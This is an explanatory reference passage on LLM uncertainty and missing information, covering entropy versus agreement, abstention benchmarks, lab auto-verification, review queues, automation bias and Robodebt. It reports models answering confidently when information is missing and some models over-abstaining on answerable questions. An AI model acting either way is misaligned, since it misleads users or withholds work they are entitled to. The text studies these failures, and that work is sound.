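He tested this on 400 passages from SQuAD, a public dataset of questions whose answers appear in accompanying passages. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini received one question per passage, along with the whole passage, its first 50, 30 or 10 per cent, or none of it. It answered each question ten times at each level, in one to three words.

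Van Buuren compared two measures of uncertainty. Agreement, which he calls confidence, is the share of the most common answer. Entropy also depends on how the remaining answers are spread:

entropy = − sum of p ln(p)

where p is the share of each distinct answer.

| How ten answers are split | Agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6, 2, 2 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
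| Ten different answers | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Agreement is the same in the second and third rows, but entropy is higher in the third because its other four answers all differ from one another.

In a subset of 148 questions that depended on the text, accuracy fell to 0.05 when the model received no text, but agreement was still 0.52. Treating that agreement as the chance of a correct answer would overestimate it tenfold. Van Buuren chose questions for which the model gave ten identical, correct answers with the full passage, so removing the text lowered agreement from 1.0 to 0.52. The abstract's claim that agreement fails to reflect the missing text is therefore too strong.

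He also chose them for having high entropy without the text, so they can't fairly show that entropy is the better measure. In the full sample, which allows a fair comparison, entropy explained 24 per cent of the variation in accuracy between questions when half the text was removed, and agreement explained 19 per cent. Entropy was somewhat better, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

The sampling settings probably raised agreement too. Van Buuren used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words more likely. For example, a model that gives three one-token answers probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent will write the first one 71 per cent of the time at that temperature.

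### The same wrong answer every time

Both measures fail if the model keeps repeating one wrong answer. One question was what "AFC" stands for, and its passage was about American football. With the passage, gpt-4o-mini correctly answered "American Football Conference". Without it, the model consistently named the Asian Football Confederation. Agreement was 1 and entropy was 0, as they would be for a well-founded answer.

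For 41 of the 400 questions, or 10.2 per cent, the model always answered correctly with the full passage and always gave the same wrong answer without it. For another 54, it answered correctly every time even without the passage, presumably from its training. The model's fixed answer without the passage was therefore wrong for 43 per cent of these 95 questions, and repeated sampling would not reveal which ones. This corresponds to filling every copy of a dataset with the same wrong values, which makes B zero in Rubin's formula.

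Van Buuren also proposes a "resolution ratio", the share of the no-text entropy that disappears when the model receives the text. Across the full sample, the complete passage removed about 81 per cent of this entropy. For the AFC question the ratio is zero by definition because there was no entropy to remove, although the passage changed ten answers from wrong to right.

The experiment used one small model from 2024. It shows that agreement can stay misleadingly high after the information is gone, so a developer shouldn't assume, without testing, that agreement will fall in another model. It can't show how often this happens in current models. Shortening the passage from the end is also a crude way to remove information, because a question answered in the first sentence is barely affected until that sentence is cut.

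Instructions also affect whether a model abstains when information is missing. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), gpt-4o-mini answered all 100 questions that lacked the necessary context, but declined all 100 when told to abstain if context was missing. Every question in the test called for abstention, so the test doesn't show whether the instruction would also have made the model refuse questions it could answer.

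### Confidence stated in words

A developer can instead ask a model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage, which takes one call rather than ten. In principle this could catch the AFC error, because the stated confidence can fall when the text is missing even if the answer stays the same.

The evidence on how well a model's stated confidence reflects its uncertainty is mixed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which stated confidence was a poor measure of uncertainty and didn't carry over well to new tasks. It also cites evidence that further training can improve stated confidence, and that with the right prompt, larger models state probabilities that better match how often they are correct.

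None of this shows that stated confidence works better than sampling when information is missing. Van Buuren didn't ask gpt-4o-mini for its confidence, and AbstentionBench counts refusals and caveats, not confidence percentages. A study comparing the two directly would remove text in steps, as van Buuren did, and check whether the model's stated confidence falls along with its accuracy.

### Declining to answer

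A model's abstention is easier to act on than an uncertainty score, such as an entropy of 1.23. AbstentionBench has more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, alongside others that it should. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. For some mathematics and science problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final question.

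Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, abstain from answering when they should. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. When they should have abstained, two reasoning models did so 24 per cent less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct answers teaches models to give a definite answer to every question.

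The written reasoning often mentioned the uncertainty, but the final answer didn't. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often a model notices that information is missing and how often it declines to answer. Training a Qwen3 model on questions with missing premises raised its abstention rate on such questions from 21.1 to 63.6 per cent. Its reasoning identified the missing information in 77.8 per cent of them, so it still answered some questions after noting that they lacked information.

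Their remedy is to train a model to say whether a question is answerable before it starts to solve it. They report that models trained this way abstained almost every time they detected a gap, but the training can't help with gaps that a model overlooks.

More recent models have some of the same weaknesses. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on 6,069 pairs of images and robot instructions, and none abstained more than 39 per cent of the time. The models abstained in 41.3 per cent of cases when the object named in the instruction was absent, but in only 2.6 per cent when the instruction could refer to several objects. Within the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort led to less abstention.

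The wording of a question also affects how often models give unfounded answers. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about invented terms and names such as "entermolecule chemistry". Six open-weight models gave unfounded answers 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4 per cent when asked what it meant, which presumes that there is something to explain.

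### High abstention rates can mislead

A model that abstains often may do so whether or not information is missing. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one and asked again. Abstention rose by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically clear for just two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

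Astra had the highest abstention rate, 63.0 per cent, even when the correct answer was available. Removing that answer raised the rate by 11.1 points. However, the models did not have the source papers, and a model that can't identify the correct answer can't detect its removal. The small average rise may therefore partly reflect the models' limited knowledge of Arctic research.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tests the effect of missing evidence more directly, using questions about satellite images that models answer with software tools. Twelve of the questions lack sufficient evidence, and each model attempted them three times, for 36 runs per model. The table compares how often models abstained in those runs with how often they abstained on questions that require recognising something in the images, where the benchmark counts abstaining as wrong.

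| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient (of 36 runs) | Abstained on recognition questions (per cent of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol almost always abstained when they should have and rarely abstained when they shouldn't have, so the failures reported in AbstentionBench no longer apply to every leading model. Twelve questions are too few to rank the best models, but chance can't explain the gap between 35 runs and 5.

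Astra and Terra had perfect scores on the questions with insufficient evidence, but they also declined to answer about two in five of the recognition questions, for which evidence was available. They typically declined after two or three tool calls, mostly without opening an image.

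## How an exception report selects records for human review

When a model abstains, a person has to handle the case. A hospital or bank may have thousands of such cases, as well as records with blanks, placeholder codes and extreme values, and it can't pay people to check them all. An exception report lists only the records that break a rule or cross a threshold. The rest go through unread, so the choice of rules and thresholds determines which errors a person could catch.

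Exception reporting is older than computers. The American engineer Frederick Taylor described it in *Shop Management*, first presented in 1903, after seeing managers try to initial every letter and report they received. Under his "exception principle", an assistant reads summary reports covering every part of the business and points out whatever is especially good or bad compared with past averages or set standards.

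Software later took over the assistant's job. In 1989, AT&T Bell Laboratories developed a system that monitored the company's billing data and raised alarms. Hospital laboratories now use similar software to decide which test results a specialist must see.

### How a hospital laboratory releases its results

Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes the system at a university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey, whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. The software releases a result without human review if it breaks none of these rules:

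| Rule | What stops a result |
|---|---|
| Quality control | The analyser's readings of control samples are out of line |
| Analyser warning | The analyser reports a fault, such as a clot in the sample |
| Sample quality | Interference, for example from burst red blood cells, exceeds a limit or can't be determined |
| Critical value | The patient may need urgent treatment |
| Measuring range | The value is outside the range that the analyser can measure |
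| Consistency | Related results conflict, such as direct bilirubin exceeding total bilirubin, which includes it |
| Delta check | The value has changed too much since the patient's last test, if that was within 90 days |
| Release limits | The value is outside a set range, usually the normal range plus an allowance for measurement error |

All the rules run at once. If a result breaks any of them, the software sends it to a specialist and names the rule.

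The limit for the delta check allows for ordinary variation in the analyser's readings (CVa) and in the patient's body (CVi), both in per cent:

limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

The √2 is there because the check compares two results, each with its own variation. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built at a Beijing hospital. For the hormone TSH, the system used 7.1 and 21.2 per cent, which gives a limit of 62 per cent. A rise from 2 to 3 would pass, but a rise from 2 to 3.5 would go to a specialist.

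Missing data can make the software hold a result or skip a check. The Turkish system holds a result if the analyser can't determine the sample's quality. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) advises Croatian laboratories never to release a result automatically if the patient's age or sex is missing. But the delta check can't run without an earlier result, so the software skips it for new patients. Even among returning patients in Beijing, only 62 per cent came back within the 60 days that the check covers. Two released results can therefore look equally sound even though one passed fewer checks.

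The Turkish laboratory changed some rules during a trial in which specialists reviewed results alongside the software. At first, the software held every result below the measuring range, such as a C-reactive protein of "below 5". Specialists easily approved these results when they matched earlier ones, so the software now releases them for several tests. The trial also showed that unstable voltage or changes in the water supply could slightly distort salt readings without breaking any rule, so the laboratory narrowed the release limits for those tests.

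The finished system released 71.1 per cent of individual test results but only 21 per cent of complete tubes, because one held result holds up the tube's whole report. If each test passed independently 71.1 per cent of the time, a tube with five tests would pass 18 per cent of the time. The median time to a result fell from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones. Çinpolat could not calculate how often the software wrongly released or held a result, so the study is not evidence that the system is safe.

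In a trial by Gao and colleagues, senior technologists reviewed 151 of the 4,540 results that had passed for release and found no errors. That is reassuring, but if the true error rate were almost 2 per cent, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. At that rate, more than 800 of the 43,224 specimens the system released over the next three months would have been released wrongly.

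### Rules, scores and model uncertainty

Most of the laboratory's checks are validity rules, which a record either passes or fails. A failed rule shows the reviewer what is wrong, but the rules catch only faults that somebody anticipated. An anomaly score, such as the one from an isolation forest, can flag an odd combination of values that no rule covers, but it doesn't show what is odd about it.

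A report can also list cases in which the model is uncertain, for example because its prediction has a wide range. Uncertainty is measured from the model's output, so the report may flag an accurate record that is hard to judge, or miss a faulty record that leads to a confident prediction.

A single rule can account for most of the records held for review. Of the results that the Beijing system held, 70.0 per cent were outside the release limits and 26.0 per cent failed the delta check. Instrument and quality-control alerts accounted for 3.6 per cent, and implausible combinations of hormones for 0.4 per cent. In *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, which covers a blood test for diabetes, a logical rule instead stopped the most results. It held 14.15 per cent of all results, about six times as many as the other rules combined.

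Counting the exceptions each rule produces therefore shows where an adjustment would save the most work. The Beijing laboratory found that its limits for three hormones were too tight. After it adjusted them, the share of specimens released automatically rose from 75.2 to 77.8 per cent.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 records are faulty, and a rule catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. It sends 900 faulty and 4,950 sound records to review, 5,850 in all. About 15 per cent of the records sent to review are faulty, and the rule misses another 100 faulty records. At five minutes per record, the review takes about 488 hours.

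The table compares this with a looser threshold, which flags fewer records, and a stricter one, which flags more. The catch rates are invented but follow the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Faulty records caught | Sound records flagged | Total to review | Faulty share of queue | Faulty records missed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 700 | 990 | 1,690 | 41% | 300 | 141 |
| Original | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 | 15% | 100 | 488 |
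| Stricter | 950 | 14,850 | 15,800 | 6% | 50 | 1,317 |

Moving from the looser threshold to the original one takes 347 more hours and finds 200 more faults, or 1.7 hours per fault. The stricter threshold takes another 829 hours to find 50 more, or almost 17 hours per fault. It is justified only if catching a fault is worth that much reviewer time. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every fault they see.

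The queue hardly shrinks when faults are rare. If only 100 of the 100,000 records were faulty, the original rule would still send 5,085 to review, and fewer than 2 per cent of them would be faulty.

A better method can reduce both the review queue and the number of missed faults. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026) compared a Thai hospital's rules for blood counts with several trained models. The test set had 12,641 samples, of which about 3,900 needed review, mostly because the analyser's count of white cell types disagreed with a manual count. The table gives approximate numbers, calculated from the study's rates, for the rules and for the best model, XGBoost, at two thresholds.

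| Method | Samples flagged | Flagged unnecessarily | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's rules | 8,230 | 4,760 | 430 |
| XGBoost, set to catch 95 per cent | 5,330 | 1,620 | 190 |
| XGBoost, set to catch 97.5 per cent | 6,520 | 2,710 | 100 |

XGBoost did better than the rules on both counts. The hospital still faces a trade-off when it chooses a threshold for the model, since the stricter setting requires about 12 more reviews for each extra sample it catches. The catch rates on the test samples were 95.04 and 97.52 per cent, so close to the targets that the researchers probably set the thresholds on those same samples. Results on new samples could be somewhat worse.

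The study also provides no evidence about incomplete records, because the researchers excluded them. They left out the delta check too, citing the models' limited ability to handle missing data, although XGBoost can process missing values directly.

### The queue and the records waiting in it

If the 100,000 records arrive every month, the original threshold creates 488 hours of review work a month. Three reviewers who each have 150 hours can clear 5,400 of the 5,850 flagged records. The remaining 450 wait, and after a year the backlog is 5,400 records, a month's work for all three reviewers.

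An organisation can raise or lower the threshold as the queue changes. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a system that must either accept a language model's answer or send it to an expert with limited time. It should send the answer if

cost of an error × P(answer is wrong) > cost of a review + cost of the added delay

The last term depends on how many cases are waiting. Suppose each waiting case costs $1 an hour, and the expert has an even chance of finishing one case each hour. If no more cases arrive, clearing b cases costs b(b + 1) dollars on average. Adding a case therefore raises the average cost by $2 if the queue is empty and by $22 if ten cases are already waiting.

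If an error costs $100, an answer with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong has an expected cost of $10. With a review cost of $4, the system sends this answer to a reviewer when the queue is empty, because the threshold is then $6. When ten cases are waiting, the threshold rises to $26 and the system accepts the same answer without review. This keeps the total cost down, but it makes whether a person checks a record depend on how many cases are waiting.

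Review also shows only whether the reviewed answers were right, because nobody checks the ones the system accepts. If answers at a certain confidence level happen to do well in the first few reviews, the system may stop sending them to an expert, and nobody would find out that they are often wrong. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have accumulated. They tested this method on mathematical and medical questions with Qwen models, assuming that the experts were always right.

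A simpler precaution is to review a random sample of unflagged records, but a small sample may contain no faulty records if faults are rare. In the example, 100 of the 94,150 unflagged records are faulty. A sample of 500 would have a 59 per cent chance of containing none of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, reviewers would need to check about 2,800 records, which would take 235 hours.

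Someone also has to decide what happens to a record while it waits. Suppose a loan application gives a monthly income of 9999, and a rule flags this as a possible placeholder code. The bank has several options:

- **Hold the application.** No wrong decision goes out, but the applicant waits, perhaps for weeks if there is a backlog.
- **Process it provisionally.** The applicant gets an answer that the bank can change later. This suits a quotation better than a payment, which may be hard to recover.
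- **Use a default.** The bank replaces 9999 with an average income and carries on. If nobody ever reviews the record, the default becomes permanent, and later users may take it for a real income.

The right choice depends on how much harm a delay would do. The Turkish laboratory holds most flagged results, but staff notify the doctor of a critical value before a specialist completes the review. The laboratory also sends every repeat of a held test to a specialist, even if the new result looks normal, so a second run can't clear a flag without review.

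### Selective prediction and learning to defer

In selective prediction, a model keeps only the cases in which its confidence reaches a threshold. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces research on the trade-off between errors and rejected cases back to 1970. Two quantities describe it:

coverage = P(confidence ≥ threshold)

selective risk = P(answer is wrong | confidence ≥ threshold)

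A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. If confidence carries useful information, the error rate falls as the model abstains on its least confident cases. Otherwise, the curve is flat.

Learning to defer also takes account of who will receive the case. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes this method as training the model together with the rule for handing over cases. Suppose an error costs $100, a review costs $10 and the model has an 80 per cent chance of being right. Handing the case to an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time reduces the expected cost of errors by $15, which justifies the $10 review. If the expert is right only 85 per cent of the time on such cases, the reduction is $5 and the model should keep the case. The expert can be a person or, as in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a stronger language model.

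Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, applied a confidence threshold to 16 language-model agents that audited patient records. In each of 750 cases, the agent answered a question such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. The possible answers were yes, no, "medically ambiguous" and "lack of data", the last of which was correct in 123 cases. The agent also stated its confidence as a percentage, and the system sent answers with confidence below the threshold to a clinician.

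The table shows risk and coverage for three of the agents on the 375 cases that the researchers used to choose thresholds. The last column is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. If an agent's confidence were uninformative, this average would equal its error rate on all cases.

| Agent's model | Errors, all cases (%) | Errors, most confident half (%) | Area under the curve (%) |
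|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.2 | 20.8 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.1 | 25.5 | 26.1 |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its errors. Chatrath and colleagues then calculated how many cases each agent would have to hand over for the whole system to reach 76 per cent reliability:

reliability = coverage × accuracy on kept cases + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of reviewers

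On the other 375 cases, Sonnet 5 met the target with 29.6 per cent of cases going to review, compared with 39.2 per cent for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, and no threshold met the target except one that sent every case to a clinician.

No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90 per cent of the time, and calculated that GPT-5.4's threshold would miss the target if reviewers were right less than 80.5 per cent of the time. The review workload can also grow quickly. For a target of 85 per cent, every agent had to hand over more than 90 per cent of cases. But the researchers had added a five-point safety margin when choosing thresholds, which raised that target to 90 per cent, the most the assumed reviewers could achieve.

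The threshold does not catch errors that an agent makes with high confidence. Sonnet 5 kept 264 cases instead of sending them to clinicians, and got about 43 of them wrong. GPT-5.4 sent more cases to clinicians and kept 228, but got about 50 of those wrong.

Learning to defer can also miss confident errors if its training data contained few similar cases or if its deferral rule relies on the same misleading evidence as the model. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that a system used in health care may fail to hand over a case when its underlying model is unreliable. Faulty data makes this more likely. If a model treats 9999, a code for missing data, as a real income, the applicant may look like an easy case. A validity rule that checks for the code catches the record however confident the model is, so uncertainty scores can't replace such rules.

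### What a useful report contains

A line such as "record 48213, income, anomaly score 0.80" leaves the reviewer to work out what happened. The table shows two entries that are more useful, one for an invented loan application and one for the four C-reactive protein readings from the start of this reference (12, 8, below 5 and below 5). The second entry is set at a clinic that calls patients back when the mean exceeds 6.

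| | Loan application | Blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Monthly income | C-reactive protein, readings 3 and 4 |
| Value received | 9999 | "Below 5", twice |
| Value substituted | 2,400, the average for the branch | 2.5 for each |
| Rule broken | Matches a known placeholder code | Result is a bound, not a number |
| Effect on the output | Approved with 9999, refused with 2,400 | Mean of 6.25, so a call back; possible means run from 5 to 7.5 |
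| Decision needed | Obtain proof of income before deciding | Decide whether to call the patient back or repeat the test |

Knowing how a missing or anomalous value affects the output helps reviewers set priorities. If a bank would refuse a loan at any plausible income, a missing income figure can wait. Naming the rule that flagged each record lets reviewers see which rules raise the most false alarms.

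The report also needs totals, because a list of flagged records omits those that the software dropped or repaired without flagging. Rimac and colleagues recommend that a laboratory testing automatic release document the percentage of results released and the reasons for stopping the others. A fuller summary for the example with 5,850 exceptions might look like this:

| Group | Records |
|---|---|
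| Received | 103,000 |
| Excluded before checking, because the file was unreadable | 3,000 |
| Checked | 100,000 |
| Flagged for review | 5,850 |
| Released without review | 94,150 |
| Released with at least one filled-in value | 11,300 |
| Released although at least one rule could not run | 36,000 |

The last two groups can overlap. A manager who saw only the 5,850 exceptions would not know that the software had excluded 3,000 records and filled in values in another 11,300. If the excluded records all came from one branch, that branch's customers would be missing from every later result.

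## What human reviewers do with flagged records

A reviewer who opens a flagged record can correct it, approve it or dismiss the flag. Reviewers dismiss some valid warnings and approve some wrong values, although the workload figures in the previous section were based on the assumption that they recognise every fault they see. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where software warns doctors about risky prescriptions and suggests diagnoses.

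### Dismissed alerts

When a doctor orders a drug that could harm the patient, prescribing software shows an alert, which the doctor can usually override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. The table gives the ranges for five kinds of alert.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden (%) | Overrides that assessors judged appropriate (%) |
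|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95 | 63–100 |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96 | 0–95 |
| Dose | 82–97 | 44–89 |
| Patient's old age | 2–87 | 14–57 |
| Dose for weak kidneys | 74–97 | 27–88 |

Doctors dismiss serious warnings too. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions over two years. Combining a type of blood thinner with another anticoagulant triggered 44 per cent of these alerts, and doctors overrode 92.4 per cent of those.

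Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many unimportant warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose software averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who overrode every alert unread would usually have been right. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can then become a habit. A doctor with that habit may miss the few alerts that matter.

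The centre later cut its alerts by 75 per cent, to about 12 per admission. If it removed only insignificant alerts, the share worth reading rose from about one in 12 to one in three. Doctors accepted the new alerts more readily, but that doesn't show they missed fewer dangers.

Some evidence suggests that more alerts cause less attention. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. However, the nurses described their own behaviour at a single point in time, and a busy ward could produce both more alerts and less attentive nurses.

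A high override rate is also weak evidence of carelessness. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that staff may override an alert because it is a duplicate or they already know about an exception. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides from 2009–11 in American primary care and classed 68.2 per cent as appropriate. The sample included eight overrides from each of the 62 providers with the highest override rates, so the result doesn't describe all providers. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

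Forcing people to stop and think doesn't end overrides either. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password, changed daily, to override an alert. They still overrode 65.3 per cent of alerts. Inattention is a poor explanation, since the pharmacist had just explained the danger to them.

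### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A reviewer who approves a wrong value makes an error of commission. Staff make an error of omission when they fail to question a faulty record because the exception report didn't list it.

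*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion (%) | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion (%) |
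|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was right, so checking only those cases would have hidden the difference between them. Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong. The experiment has no figures for radiologists working without advice, so the drop in accuracy combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. It also used a simulated product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time after the first 10 cases. A more accurate product would make fewer wrong suggestions, but reviewers might trust each one more.

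Recent experiments with language models show a similar pattern, less precisely. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered again after seeing a model's response, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the response was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The odds ratio was about 46, but its 95 per cent interval runs from 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is unknown. An unchanged answer may also mean the physician rejected the advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

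*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents at two levels of radiology training on written breast-imaging cases. More training strongly protected against the bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If half of the less trained group's answers showed the bias, that ratio would imply about 8 per cent in the other group. The experiment had only 20 residents, and they read descriptions of images instead of viewing them.

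People also ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Reviewers can therefore err by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and training them simply to distrust the AI would replace some errors with others.

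### Why a filled-in value is harder to catch than a blank

Suppose the bank in the previous section fills a blank income with its branch average of 2,400. A reviewer who saw the blank would know to ask for the missing income, but the 2,400 looks like any other income and passes a range check.

A more careful imputation can be even harder to spot. If the software estimates the applicant's income from their job, age and rent, the estimate will agree with all three, so a reviewer who checks it against those fields will find nothing wrong. Only outside evidence, such as a payslip, can show that the figure is false.

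This argument fits *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. The paper also reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

Showing reviewers more information on the screen does not seem to reliably improve their decisions. According to the same review, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Seeing the language model's reasoning about blood diseases did not improve the physicians' performance.

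However, those explanations gave reasons to accept the machine's answer, whereas a label such as "income missing, branch average used" shows the reviewer that the answer lacks evidence. None of these experiments compared labelled estimates with unlabelled ones, so they did not test the benefit of labelling, though it is plausible. A label takes little effort to add, and without one the reviewer cannot know that a payslip is needed.

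### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that filled in missing income records with averages and used them to demand repayment of welfare benefits. It began with pilots in 2015, and the government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer as saying that the scheme was not technically an AI system. Its arithmetic was simple, so the error is easy to follow.

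Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of a 2023 report by a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services had the earnings people had declared, but the tax office had employers' totals for longer periods, often the whole year. If the two sources disagreed and the person didn't explain why, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights.

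CPSA's *Is Robodebt targeting pensioners now* gives an example of someone who earned $4,000 in four weeks of full-time work and nothing for the rest of the year. The fortnightly benefit is $750 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned:

benefit = the larger of 0 and (750 − income / 2)

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Two fortnights at work | $2,000 each, so no benefit | $153.85 each, so a benefit of $673.08 |
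| Other 24 fortnights | $0 each, so a benefit of $750 | $153.85 each, so a benefit of $673.08 |
| Benefit due for the year | $18,000 | $17,500 |

The person correctly received $18,000, but the average makes it look like an overpayment of $500.

The data error was mean filling. Averaging keeps the annual total right, but because the benefit stops falling at zero, the benefit calculated from average income can differ from the average of the true benefits. Under this simplified formula, averaging can reduce the calculated entitlement but never increase it. The real rules let people earn some money before their benefit fell, so the effect was less uniform. For someone with the same wage every fortnight, averaging gave the right answer. Haste also caused other data errors, such as counting the same earnings twice because an employer's name didn't match.

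The legal error was treating average income as proof of a debt. Australian law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings over matching periods. An average alone was therefore insufficient even when it was correct. The scheme also added a 10 per cent penalty without evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income.

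The administrative errors removed the checks that could have caught the other errors. Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about 14 times the previous number of reviews per year, and aimed to handle most of them online. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

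The recipients had to do the checking instead. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to steer people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Some of the others had moved and may never have received the letter, but the system used the lack of a reply as grounds for filling in other missing data and raising debts against them.

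The error could go unnoticed even when people replied. Some logged on and correctly confirmed their employer's total, but nobody had warned them that the system would then average it over the whole period. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online system, had debts based on averages.

Outside oversight failed because officials withheld or misrepresented information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and that another had misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

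The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. Some recipients may have received too much, but an average couldn't show who they were or how much they owed.

### Why flagged records cannot reveal the miss rate

Reviewing an exception report shows how many of the flagged records are faulty. It can't show what share of all faults the report missed:

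miss rate = faults missed / (faults caught + faults missed)

In the previous section's example, the rules flagged 5,850 of 100,000 records, and 900 of those were faulty. Reviewers would see the same result in either of these cases:

| Faults confirmed among flagged records | Faults among the 94,150 unflagged records | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 900 of 5,850 | 100 | 10% |
| 900 of 5,850 | 2,100 | 70% |

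Only a check of unflagged records can tell them apart. Suppose an auditor examines a random sample of 2,800 of the 94,150 unflagged records and finds three faults. That suggests about 101 missed faults in total and a miss rate of 10 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 2 to 25 per cent, because the auditor found only three faults, but it clearly rules out 70 per cent.

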